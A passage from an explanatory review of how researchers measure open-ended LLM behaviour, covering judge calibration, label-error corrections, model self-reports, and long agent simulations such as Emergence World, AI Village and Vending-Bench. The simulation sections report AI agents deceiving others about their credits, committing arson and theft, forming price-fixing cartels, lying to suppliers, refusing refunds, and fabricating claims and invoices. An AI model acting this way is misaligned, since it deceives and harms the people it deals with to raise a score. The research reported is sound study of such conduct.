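Different judges also use a scale differently, so a 7 from one may mean the same as a 5 from another. Züfle and colleagues propose running every judge on the same 32 human-scored conversations, then shifting and rescaling its scores to match the average and standard deviation of the human scores. Suppose the human scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. An 8 from the judge is 1.5 standard deviations above the judge's average, so it becomes 7 + 1.5 × 1 = 8.5.

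This calibration makes averages comparable, but it can't change how a judge ranks conversations. The researchers applied it to 200 voice conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with a human agent or an AI system. The judges' score distributions became three to ten times closer to each other. However, most judges picked the better conversation no more often than a rule that always chose the shorter one. That rule was right 65.0% of the time about which agent had handled the task better and 60.4% about which sounded more human. Human raters were right 84.2% and 86.7% of the time.

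### How labeling errors change a rate

Studies of open-ended behavior often report the share of runs that show something, such as a bliss ending. *Sensitivity* is the share of runs with the behavior that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of runs without it that the judge leaves unflagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both from a calibration set that people have labeled too. The flagged runs are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, and solving for the true rate gives:

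**corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. This means that about 67 runs have the behavior. The judge catches 53 of them and also flags 47 of the other 933, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. Small changes in specificity have a large effect:

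| Specificity | Corrected rate when the judge flags 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.92 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.90, false alarms alone would produce a flagged rate of 10%, so the behavior might not exist at all.

Researchers have to estimate specificity, and the estimate is uncertain when the calibration set is small. If a person labels 100 runs as free of the behavior and the judge flags five of them, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 0.89 to 0.98. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.80, the corrected rate could then be from zero to 10%.

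*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates become unstable when the judge is weak. The formula's denominator then approaches zero, which magnifies every error in the numerator. Zhao and colleagues' counts for planning imply a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.67, so the denominator is only about 0.30. A one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate would become an error of more than three points in the corrected rate.

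A judge may also make more mistakes with one model's writing than another's, which would distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models both show spiritual behavior in 5% of runs, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. If its specificity is 0.98 for a model that writes plainly and 0.90 for one that often uses metaphors, it will flag 5.9% of the first model's runs and 13.5% of the second's. The same paper therefore advises researchers not to use one calibration for several models without justifying it.

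### Correcting labels with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a large set of judge labels with a small set of human ones. The researcher takes the judge's average over all runs, then adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label on a random sample. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 10,000 runs. A person labels a random sample of 200 and finds the behavior in 14, while the judge flags 21 of the same 200. The judge's rate is too high by 7 ÷ 200 = 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.5%.

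The person's labels alone would have given 7%, but adding the judge's labels can reduce the margin of error. With the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 from before, the margin would be about ±3.5 points from the human labels alone and ±3.4 points after the full correction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge's labels receive. The best weight here is about one half, which reduces the margin to ±2.7 points. Without the judge, a person would have to label about 330 runs instead of 200 to get the same margin.

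Another refinement is to predict when the judge will disagree with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between two chatbot answers in 68.34% of cases. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 and people would agree on, so that a correction could use GPT-5.2's labels selectively.

*Design-based supervised learning* makes a similar correction for comparisons and regressions. It starts with the judge's label for every run. If a person also labeled the run, it adds the person's label minus the judge's, divided by the probability that the run was chosen for human labeling. Suppose the judge flags a run (1), the person doesn't (0), and the probability was 1 in 50. The corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.02 = −49. That number is meaningless for a single run, but the run represents about 50 similar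 ones, and across many runs the errors cancel on average. The method requires the researcher to know those probabilities, so it doesn't work if someone picked the most interesting transcripts to check.

### When the choice of judge decides the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labeling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies, using several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels led to a different result from the human labels.

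The best models gave wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest ones for about half. The models missed real differences more often than they found false ones. Even when a model correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was typically off by 41 to 77%.

The term "LLM hacking" refers to wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or other settings, whether or not the researcher intends them. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Each task had at least 90 combinations and a single failure counted, so these figures show how often a dishonest researcher could get a wrong result by choosing among them. The 31% figure is a better guide to an honest researcher's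 risk.

Better prompts are not an easy solution. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 8% for how accurately the model labeled and 21% for the task. The strongest predictor was how close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance, with error rates approaching 70% near the threshold. Current models may do better than the judges tested, which came from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, but even the highly accurate judges made some of these errors.

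Using only 100 human labels and no judge produced a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives to the intended level, but they increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A correction can therefore prevent a false claim that two models differ, but it can't supply information missing from a weak judge's labels.

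### A rubric with only one destination

A codebook can also build in a result before the judge reads anything. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to identify which phase of the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" a conversation is in:

| Phase | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 1. Initialization | Exchanges about tasks and information |
| 2. Metacognitive transition | Remarks about the conversation itself |
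| 3. Philosophical exploration | Consciousness, reality and meaning |
| 4. Gratitude emergence | Thanks and emotional language |
| 5. Spiritual or meditative convergence | Unity, transcendence and poetic expression |
| 6. Symbolic compression | Emoji, symbols and very little ordinary prose |

The prompt has no "none of these" option, so the judge must place every conversation somewhere on the path to bliss. Two copies of Grok 4.3 discussed a lawsuit over a flood and by the end were following sanctions and appeals in great detail. The judge labeled that conversation "initialization". It chose "gratitude emergence" for a GPT-4.1 nano conversation that ended with advice on making a PDF. A reader who saw only the labels would think both conversations had started toward bliss and stopped early.

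The definitions also leave gaps between the phases. Phase 1 has less than 5% metacognitive content, phase 2 has 25 to 40%, and phase 3 has 60 to 75%, so a conversation with 15% or 50% fits none of them. The phases come from an earlier project by Recursive Labs, which classified dialogues with rules and human review. In the new study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled whole conversations and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the windows. Both were among the seven models whose conversations they judged. The researchers report that they checked their separate safety judge against a stronger model, with a kappa of 0.91, but they report no comparison of the phase labels with human readers.

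Two models saying goodbye may write very short, repetitive messages, which could look like phase 6. The researchers therefore accepted a phase 6 label only if at least four consecutive windows before the final block of identical messages were in phase 4 or higher. Otherwise, they gave the run the highest phase it had sustained for four windows. This is a sensible safeguard against mistaking goodbyes for phase 6, though it uses labels from the same rubric.

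They then treated the phases as numbers and plotted how fast the number changed. In the bliss models, the rate approached zero in phases 5 and 6, which they interpreted as convergence on a stable state. But the scale ends at 6, so the score of a conversation that keeps climbing has to level off there. The flood conversation also seems to have settled, since its later messages kept returning to the same court case with the same opening words, but the scale has no position for that kind of stability.

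The spiritual text is in the transcripts themselves and isn't an artifact of the rubric. One conversation between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with lines about peaceful silence and deep recognition, and copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite exchanged the single word "Presence." The transcripts are good evidence that such endings occur in several models, weaker evidence of how often they occur, and still weaker evidence of a fixed sequence of phases. A fairer test would shuffle the labels, leave out the name of the phenomenon, allow the answer "none of these", and include ordinary human conversations to see how many the judge labels spiritual.

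### Is human agreement the right standard?

All these checks treat human labels as the reference, but people don't always agree. On two politeness tasks in Baumann and colleagues' collection, human agreement was only 0.26 and 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two labelers. The average across tasks with a reported alpha was 0.91, partly because the researchers removed items on which people disagreed. Removing these items gave them a clear reference but also excluded many of the cases that would be most common in a study of whether a conversation is warm, spiritual or manipulative.

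Readers sometimes disagree because they are careless or because a definition is vague, and a researcher can improve the definition. But careful readers may also understand the same text differently. If six out of ten readers call a conversation spiritual, a judge that gives the majority label will match a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. Reporting that 60% of readers found the conversation spiritual is more accurate than picking one label and counting the readers who disagreed as wrong.

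A model judge can lead to wrong conclusions even on tasks where people agree on the labels. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often model judges led to wrong conclusions about it.

It also matters whose view the label is meant to capture. Züfle and colleagues' study of strangers compared the labels with how the participants felt. An outside reader might also misjudge those feelings, so the correlation of 0.32 may partly reflect how little a recording reveals. In a simulation, researchers can sometimes check a label against logs of what happened, but they have no such record of a person's mood.

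### Asking the model itself

Some researchers ask the model to rate itself. In welfare assessments, for example, models have rated their own sentiment on a numerical scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left these questions and answers out of the rest of the conversation so that one rating couldn't affect the next.

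They compared the ratings with *probes*, which measure a state from a model's internal activity. To build the happiness probe, they recorded this activity while the model answered neutral questions, first when instructed to be sad and then when instructed to be happy. The difference between the average activity in the two cases defines a direction, and the probe score is how far later activity lies along it. To check the probes, they pushed the model's activity along each direction, and another model usually recognized the intended change in the first model's writing.

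The ratings were only weakly associated with the probe scores from the response just before the question. Across the four states, a one-standard-deviation difference in probe score went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. When the probe scores were measured as the model began its answer, the difference was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. For happiness, interest and focus, the ratings rose over the ten turns while the probe scores fell.

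Asking a model how it felt moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. Someone who wants to know how a model felt before the question may therefore get a number related to its state afterward.

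The ratings had some connection to the internal states. When the researchers pushed the activity along a probe direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, and choosing among the four probes at random would give 8 on average. A finer statistical test found a slightly stronger association with the matching probe than with the others. The model's ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of the user almost as much as its ratings of "the assistant", which should mean the same thing as the model.

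Probes are also imperfect, because they may measure the emotion a response expresses rather than any underlying state. The stronger association after the question may be partly an artifact, because the probe reads the same internal activity that is about to produce the number. Martorell and Bianchi tested only one wording per state and didn't let the models reason before answering. The association with the state before the question wasn't stronger in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters, so this result may not hold for the much larger models that developers now assess.

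A preceding conversation can even determine whether a model answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a 42-question survey about its view of the world. It answered every question when the survey came alone, but declined them all when the survey followed a self-play conversation.

Models' self-descriptions also predict their behavior poorly. Zhao and colleagues compared the behavioral traits they measured in models with the scores the models gave themselves on a personality questionnaire. A trait they call "energetic", which reflects lively first-person narration, correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behavior at around 0.30. Errors by the LLM judge can't explain this result, because the researchers measured the "energetic" trait by counting words.

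## What do simulations that run for days or weeks show?

When an agent in a simulated world says it has no money left, a researcher can check its balance in the program's records. Long simulations also leave time for behavior that doesn't fit into a 30-turn conversation, such as breaking a promise, running out of resources, or taking revenge for something that happened a week earlier.

### How a simulated world works

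Over a few simulated days, agents in Stanford's Smallville (2023) stored memories, rated their importance and reflected on them. In Altera AI's Project Sid (2024), large groups of agents spent four hours in Minecraft, where they took on different occupations and spread a religion.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated worlds for 15 days each. Every world had ten agents with the same set of roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and the worlds differed only in the model behind the agents. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. Most of these models were their developers' cheaper ones, because 15 days of continuous activity is expensive.

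A model keeps no memory between calls, so at every turn the program has to describe the agent's situation in a prompt built from its database. The prompt gives the time, the weather, and the agent's role, location, relationships, memories and needs. The model responds with a tool call, such as walking to the library or sending a message. The program checks whether the call meets its conditions, updates the simulated world, records the action and returns the result. The model can then make more calls until it ends its turn by naming its mood. The program discards any text outside a tool call.

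Each agent has three kinds of memory: a searchable, dated record of events, a diary that sums up its experiences, and a list of its relationships with labels and levels of trust. It also has more than 120 tools. The program restricts some of them to certain places, so an agent can't do research at the public library just by claiming to be there. Punching, stealing and arson are banned, and the prompt and tool descriptions call them criminal, but the tools for them still work.

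Agents need a steady supply of credits to survive. They start with three, and their energy falls constantly. Recharging costs credits, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A proposal with 70% support can change the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent.

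The agents therefore have something to do, and a researcher can score whether they survive. But the world as a whole has no assigned goal, so there is no right answer to the question of what kind of society they should build.

### Five worlds, five outcomes

The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's blog post about the same study. The other columns come from the paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Governance | Key trait |
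|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | Strong | Stability |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate | Shared hallucination |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Fragile | Complexity |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Low | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | Dysfunction |

All the agents in the Grok world died within four days. Their first fight began with a punch on the first day, and within 90 minutes they were threatening and stealing from each other. Agents in this world die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them. The crime may have contributed to the deaths, since a robbed agent can't pay to recharge, but the totals don't show that it caused them. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought, but they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

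"Shared hallucination" means that the Gemini agents told each other elaborate stories with no basis in the world's records. Akkil and colleagues assigned these labels themselves, and the labels don't always fit their definitions. The paper defines collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the end, and three of the five worlds meet that definition. Its definition of dysfunction requires the population to be intact, but no agents in the GPT-5-mini world survived.

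The figures come from one representative run per world, so they don't show how closely repeated runs agree. Akkil and colleagues explicitly decline to rank the models, but Angelo (2026) ranked them based on the same runs in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

### What the indicators count

Akkil and colleagues describe each world with eleven indicators and call the list deliberately partial. The first three are survival (including any new agents, of which there were none), successful crimes, and the share of votes cast in favor of proposals. The other eight appear below for the worlds with survivors:

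| Indicator | What it counts | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space exploration | Share of buildings that at least three agents visited | 88.2% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Tool exploration | Share of 117 standard tools that at least three agents used | 72.6% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| Public expression | Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 360 |
| Social fabric | Declared relationships, out of 90 possible | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
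| Economy | Gini coefficient of credits (0 means equal shares) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Constitutional growth | New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 |
| Soft violations | Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| Tool expansion | New tools that agents created | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The social indicator has two more parts, which measure how varied the relationships are. The economic indicator also tracks how many credits agents give each other. This was highest in the mixed world, at 4.44 per agent per day.

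How the worlds compare depends on whether crimes are counted in total or per day. The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but it lasted 15 days and the Grok world about four, so both averaged about 46 crimes a day. The share of actions that broke the rules was also similar, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok. Akkil and colleagues chose totals to keep bursts and plateaus visible, which is reasonable for a chart over time, but a rate is better for comparing worlds that ran for different lengths of time.

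The mixed world's crime total leveled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that most of the agents were dead, since the company's blog post says the plateau began when seven of the ten died. Similarly, the GPT-5-mini world had only two crimes, but its agents did so little that the low count is weak evidence of good conduct.

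The social indicator counts a declared rivalry as a relationship. Akkil and colleagues say a value above 0.40 indicates a well-connected society, and only the world with 683 crimes scored that high. The Gini coefficient covers only survivors, so in the mixed world, which had three, it can't exceed 0.67. That world's 0.59 is close to the maximum but still below 0.60, the level Akkil and colleagues treat as substantial concentration.

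Even the crime counts are inconsistent. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. One agent, Flora, set 28 fires according to that breakdown but 56 according to the paper's account of Flora's arson campaign. The breakdown also includes at least one act of intimidation, which isn't a crime under the indicator's definition. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, so the ranking of the worlds by crime is more reliable than the exact totals.

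### Is 98% approval a sign of good government?

The agents in the Claude world cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favor. Akkil and colleagues consider 55 to 85% approval healthy and anything above 85% a rubber stamp. But they call the Claude world's governance strong and its regime deliberative, arguing that so many votes suggest active engagement. In the blog post, the company describes the same voting as a rubber-stamp dynamic with little meaningful dissent.

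The two verdicts come from different definitions. To count as stable deliberative governance, a world needs frequent proposals and votes, an intact population, few violations and lasting additions to its rules, but it doesn't need any disagreement. The 55–85% band is based only on disagreement, regardless of how much the government gets done.

The healthy band is questionable because a world could stay in it and never pass a proposal. Suppose five of the nine agents other than the proposer vote for each proposal and four vote against. Then 56% of the votes are in favor, which is within the band. But the proposer counts as a sixth supporter, and six out of ten is short of the 70% required to pass.

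The voting procedure also affects the percentage. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it. The average proposal in the Claude world received 5.7 votes, so about three agents didn't vote. This can't explain the 98% on its own, because opponents who voted as promptly as supporters would have been counted. But the count could still miss opponents who waited or chose not to vote.

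The near-unanimity is more striking because the agents' prompt instructed them to weigh pros and cons and not simply vote for everything. But agents can comment on proposals and revise them before a vote, so they may have dealt with objections earlier. Checking the logs for whether drafts changed in response to criticism would give better evidence of deliberation than any voting percentage.

### Counting only what the records confirm

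The indicator for soft violations is better designed. Lies and attempts to buy votes are ordinary speech, so a program can't count them the way it counts uses of a tool. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then checked every flag against the records of credits, votes, proposals and actions, and counted only the confirmed cases.

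| World | Flagged | Confirmed | Announced experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 39 of the 81 flags were confirmed as deception. In a typical confirmed case, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, but the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. In one false alarm, the judge flagged an agent for fabricating a story about theft and arson, but the records showed that both had happened. A statistical correction can estimate the number of such mistakes, but checking the records also shows which flags are wrong.

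The agents' writing could mislead a human reader too. In the mixed world, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent named Lux as implemented. The survivors wrote a welcome protocol and a letter to the newcomer, but the list of residents shows that Lux never existed.

Checking the records removes false alarms, but it can't find lies that the judge missed. The judge received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and a few batches of 50 actions failed and were counted as clean. Some kinds of lie are also easier to confirm from the records than others. A false claim about a bank balance is easy to check, but half of the flags in the Gemini world concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute.

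The results also depend on whether an offer counts or only a completed deal. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all the worlds only two vote trades and no bribes went through. Akkil and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge overcounts. But many legal systems treat offering a bribe as an offense, so a study of the agents' conduct should report the offers too.

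The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, which is a good reason not to combine the two into one safety score. The deception count doesn't show that Claude agents were the most inclined to lie, because they were active for the full 15 days. Their 18 cases come to 1.2 per day, compared with about one per day in the Grok world. The cases also aren't independent, because a false claim sent to five agents counts five times. All 29 flags in the Claude world came from roughly six episodes.

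### What a shorter run would have missed

In the Claude world, all 29 of the judge's flags came after the first nine dates of the log. A researcher who stopped after a week would have reported a society without crime or deception, and no short conversation could have revealed the change.

Akkil and colleagues report that the five simulated worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and they infer that early data might predict how a long run will end. But two of the worlds were already extinct by then, so their first-week data included the outcome. The Claude world showed no sign in its first week of the deception that followed. Early warning may still be possible, but testing this would require predicting outcomes from the first day or two and checking the predictions on new runs.

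### Do agents pick up bad habits from their neighbors?

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offenses in the breakdown. The Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the Grok world. The Claude agents committed three offenses in 8,168 actions, up from none.

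Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's conduct partly depends on the norms of those around it. All three Claude offenses came from one agent, Kade, on the tenth day. Flora had burned down Kade's home and set fire to the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade had no arsonist to respond to in the Claude world, so comparing the two worlds can't show whether its norms changed or it was reacting to provocation. Retaliation seems the more natural explanation, especially since Kade's other 4,119 actions broke no rules.

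The drop among the Grok agents is larger, but it may be partly due to the roles they played rather than to their neighbors. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok world but only three in the mixed world, where Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. Agents in those two roles had been involved in the Grok world's first fights, and the instructions differ greatly from role to role. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would separate the effect of the role from that of the neighbors.

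### Loose goals on the real internet

The agents in AI Village use the internet instead of living in an invented town. Each has its own computer and email account, and they share a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the organizers gave 19 models a series of 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or building an audience for a newsletter. The agents worked for two to five hours a day, and each goal took 20 to 80 hours. Some goals had an obvious measure of success, such as the amount raised for charity, which was about $2,000, but a goal like "acts of kindness" doesn't specify what a good result would be.

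Because the agents dealt with real people, the organizers could observe consequences that would have to be invented in a simulated town. For the kindness goal, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients considered spam. While pursuing two other goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

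Long-lasting memory also created problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and recorded these mistakes as faults in the system. It then expected more faults, spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published a plea for help. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents treated it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours. Researchers might see the same false claim in a conversation between two models, but they wouldn't see it spread through a team and take up a day of work.

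The organizers also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This narrow definition excludes cases in which o3 couldn't find data, produced plausible placeholders and later treated them as real, as it often did.

The organizers reasonably describe their observations as existence proofs, because each model had a single instance with a single history. Nobody knows whether another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have concluded it was trapped. The organizers could sometimes test an explanation by repeating a goal under different conditions. For example, in a gaming contest, agents copied each other's choice of game after reading about it in the chat. When the organizers repeated the contest without that shared information, each agent stayed with the first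 game it had found.

### What a money score leaves out

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by contrast, used a long task with a clear score. An agent ran a simulated vending machine, and although every step was simple, performance often deteriorated over a long run. The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told in its prompt that it will be judged solely on its year-end bank balance. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

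The agent's balance is both the goal and the score, so the test isn't an open-ended interaction, but it leaves nearly everything about the agent's conduct open. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalled that Andon Labs hadn't designed the test to provoke misconduct. Runs with Claude Opus 4.6 led the company to shift its attention from how much the agents earned to how they earned it.

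Inc. reported that in one Arena game, Opus 4.6 invited a rival to join a cartel that would price soda, chips and candy at $2.50 and water at $3.00. The price of water rose to $3.00. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several simulated months later, which a short test could not have shown.

Later models behaved differently, and not in step with their scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has these results. The balances are averages from games with a single agent, and the remarks on cartels concern Arena:

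| Model | Final balance | Conduct outside the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels about thirty times |

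The final balance doesn't indicate whether a model was honest, since the best-scoring model never lied and the runner-up did. A lie can even raise it. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when the real price was $1.35. The new supplier matched the invented price, and the final balance doesn't distinguish this from skillful purchasing.

In one Arena game, Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved toward similar arrangements. TechRepublic also reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games. Some agents justify refusing refunds by saying that the customer is only simulated, which makes it harder to predict how they would treat a real one.

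Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Emergence World's ledger can prove that a statement was false, but not always that the agent knew it. AI Village required the agent to have expressed an intention to deceive. An agent that repeats an invented figure after forgetting where it came from could be classified as lying based on the ledger but not under the other two rules, so counts of deception from the three projects aren't comparable.

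It is hard to tell from a final score why an agent succeeded or failed, so *AutoVend* (2026), a later business simulation, adds separate measures for different parts of the operation. Andon Labs monitors capability and misbehavior as two categories in its real vending machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Profit is even less informative when no agent earns any. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned no revenue, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431, mostly for work that an agent running on Qwen 3.8 hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

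In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models invent and run real businesses, each with $1,000 in capital. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 businesses lost money in the first 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, so a model that spent nothing would have ranked higher.

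## How much does a simulated result depend on its set-up?

Nobody knows whether the Grok agents in Emergence World would still have started fighting on the first day if their roles had been worded differently.

The choices in this section affect what happens during a run, whereas the encoder and the number of topic clusters affect how a researcher describes it afterward. Some choices change the simulated world, for example its network, how long agents remember, or how often they act. Others change only whether the program gives the model the same facts as prose, bullet points or a table. We should expect a different society if agents act more often, but not if a researcher only turns a paragraph into bullet points.

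*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, running each condition 30 times.

### One persona in three formats

The first simulation was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

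Two copies of a model played each other with the same persona. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, and adjusts to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote this description as plain prose, as a bullet list, and as a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% of the time with the list.

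| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The prose and list versions differ slightly in wording as well as format. The prose ends with "while staying competitive", and the list has a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive". The list and the table are a cleaner comparison because they contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the list. Gemini behaved almost identically with both, so it may have responded to the difference in wording between the prose and the list rather than to the layout.

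GPT-5.2 played 300 rounds with each format, and its average payoff was 1.48 points per round lower with the list. Together, the published payoff and cooperation averages imply that the two copies still usually made the same choice, but mostly switched from cooperating to defecting: both cooperated in 233 fewer rounds, both defected in 218 more, and they chose differently in only 15 more.

If the program couldn't read a model's answer after a retry, it counted the answer as a defection, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would make the model seem less cooperative. Ye and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Unreadable answers are unlikely to explain a 75-point drop, since the model only had to return one of two words and a short reason.

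### Framing and memory

The researchers also kept the prose persona the same and changed the description of the game. A moral version, which offered the choice to "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" the other player, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard version. The largest difference between any two descriptions was 8.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 for Claude Haiku and 9.0 for Gemini, though Gemini's was not statistically significant.

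These descriptions are not equivalent. The word "exploit" implies that one of the options is wrong. A third version described cooperation as "safer" and defection as "riskier", although a cooperator can get nothing in a round and a defector always gets at least 1 point. A model that responds to such a description is responding to new information, and some of that information is misleading.

Finally, the researchers presented the history of the game as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. Gemini's largest shift was 13.8 points, but its runs varied so much that the result was not significant. We therefore can't conclude that Gemini is insensitive to how the history is presented.

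### Does interaction amplify the effect?

A small change in one agent's behavior can alter what the next agent sees, and so on. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They compared the effect of a format change in the two settings:

**amplification = size of the shift when two models play each other − average size of the shift against the four fixed strategies**

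They ignore the sign of each shift before averaging. Otherwise, a rise of 20 points against one strategy and a fall of 20 against another would cancel out and look like no effect. For the change from prose to list, the results were:

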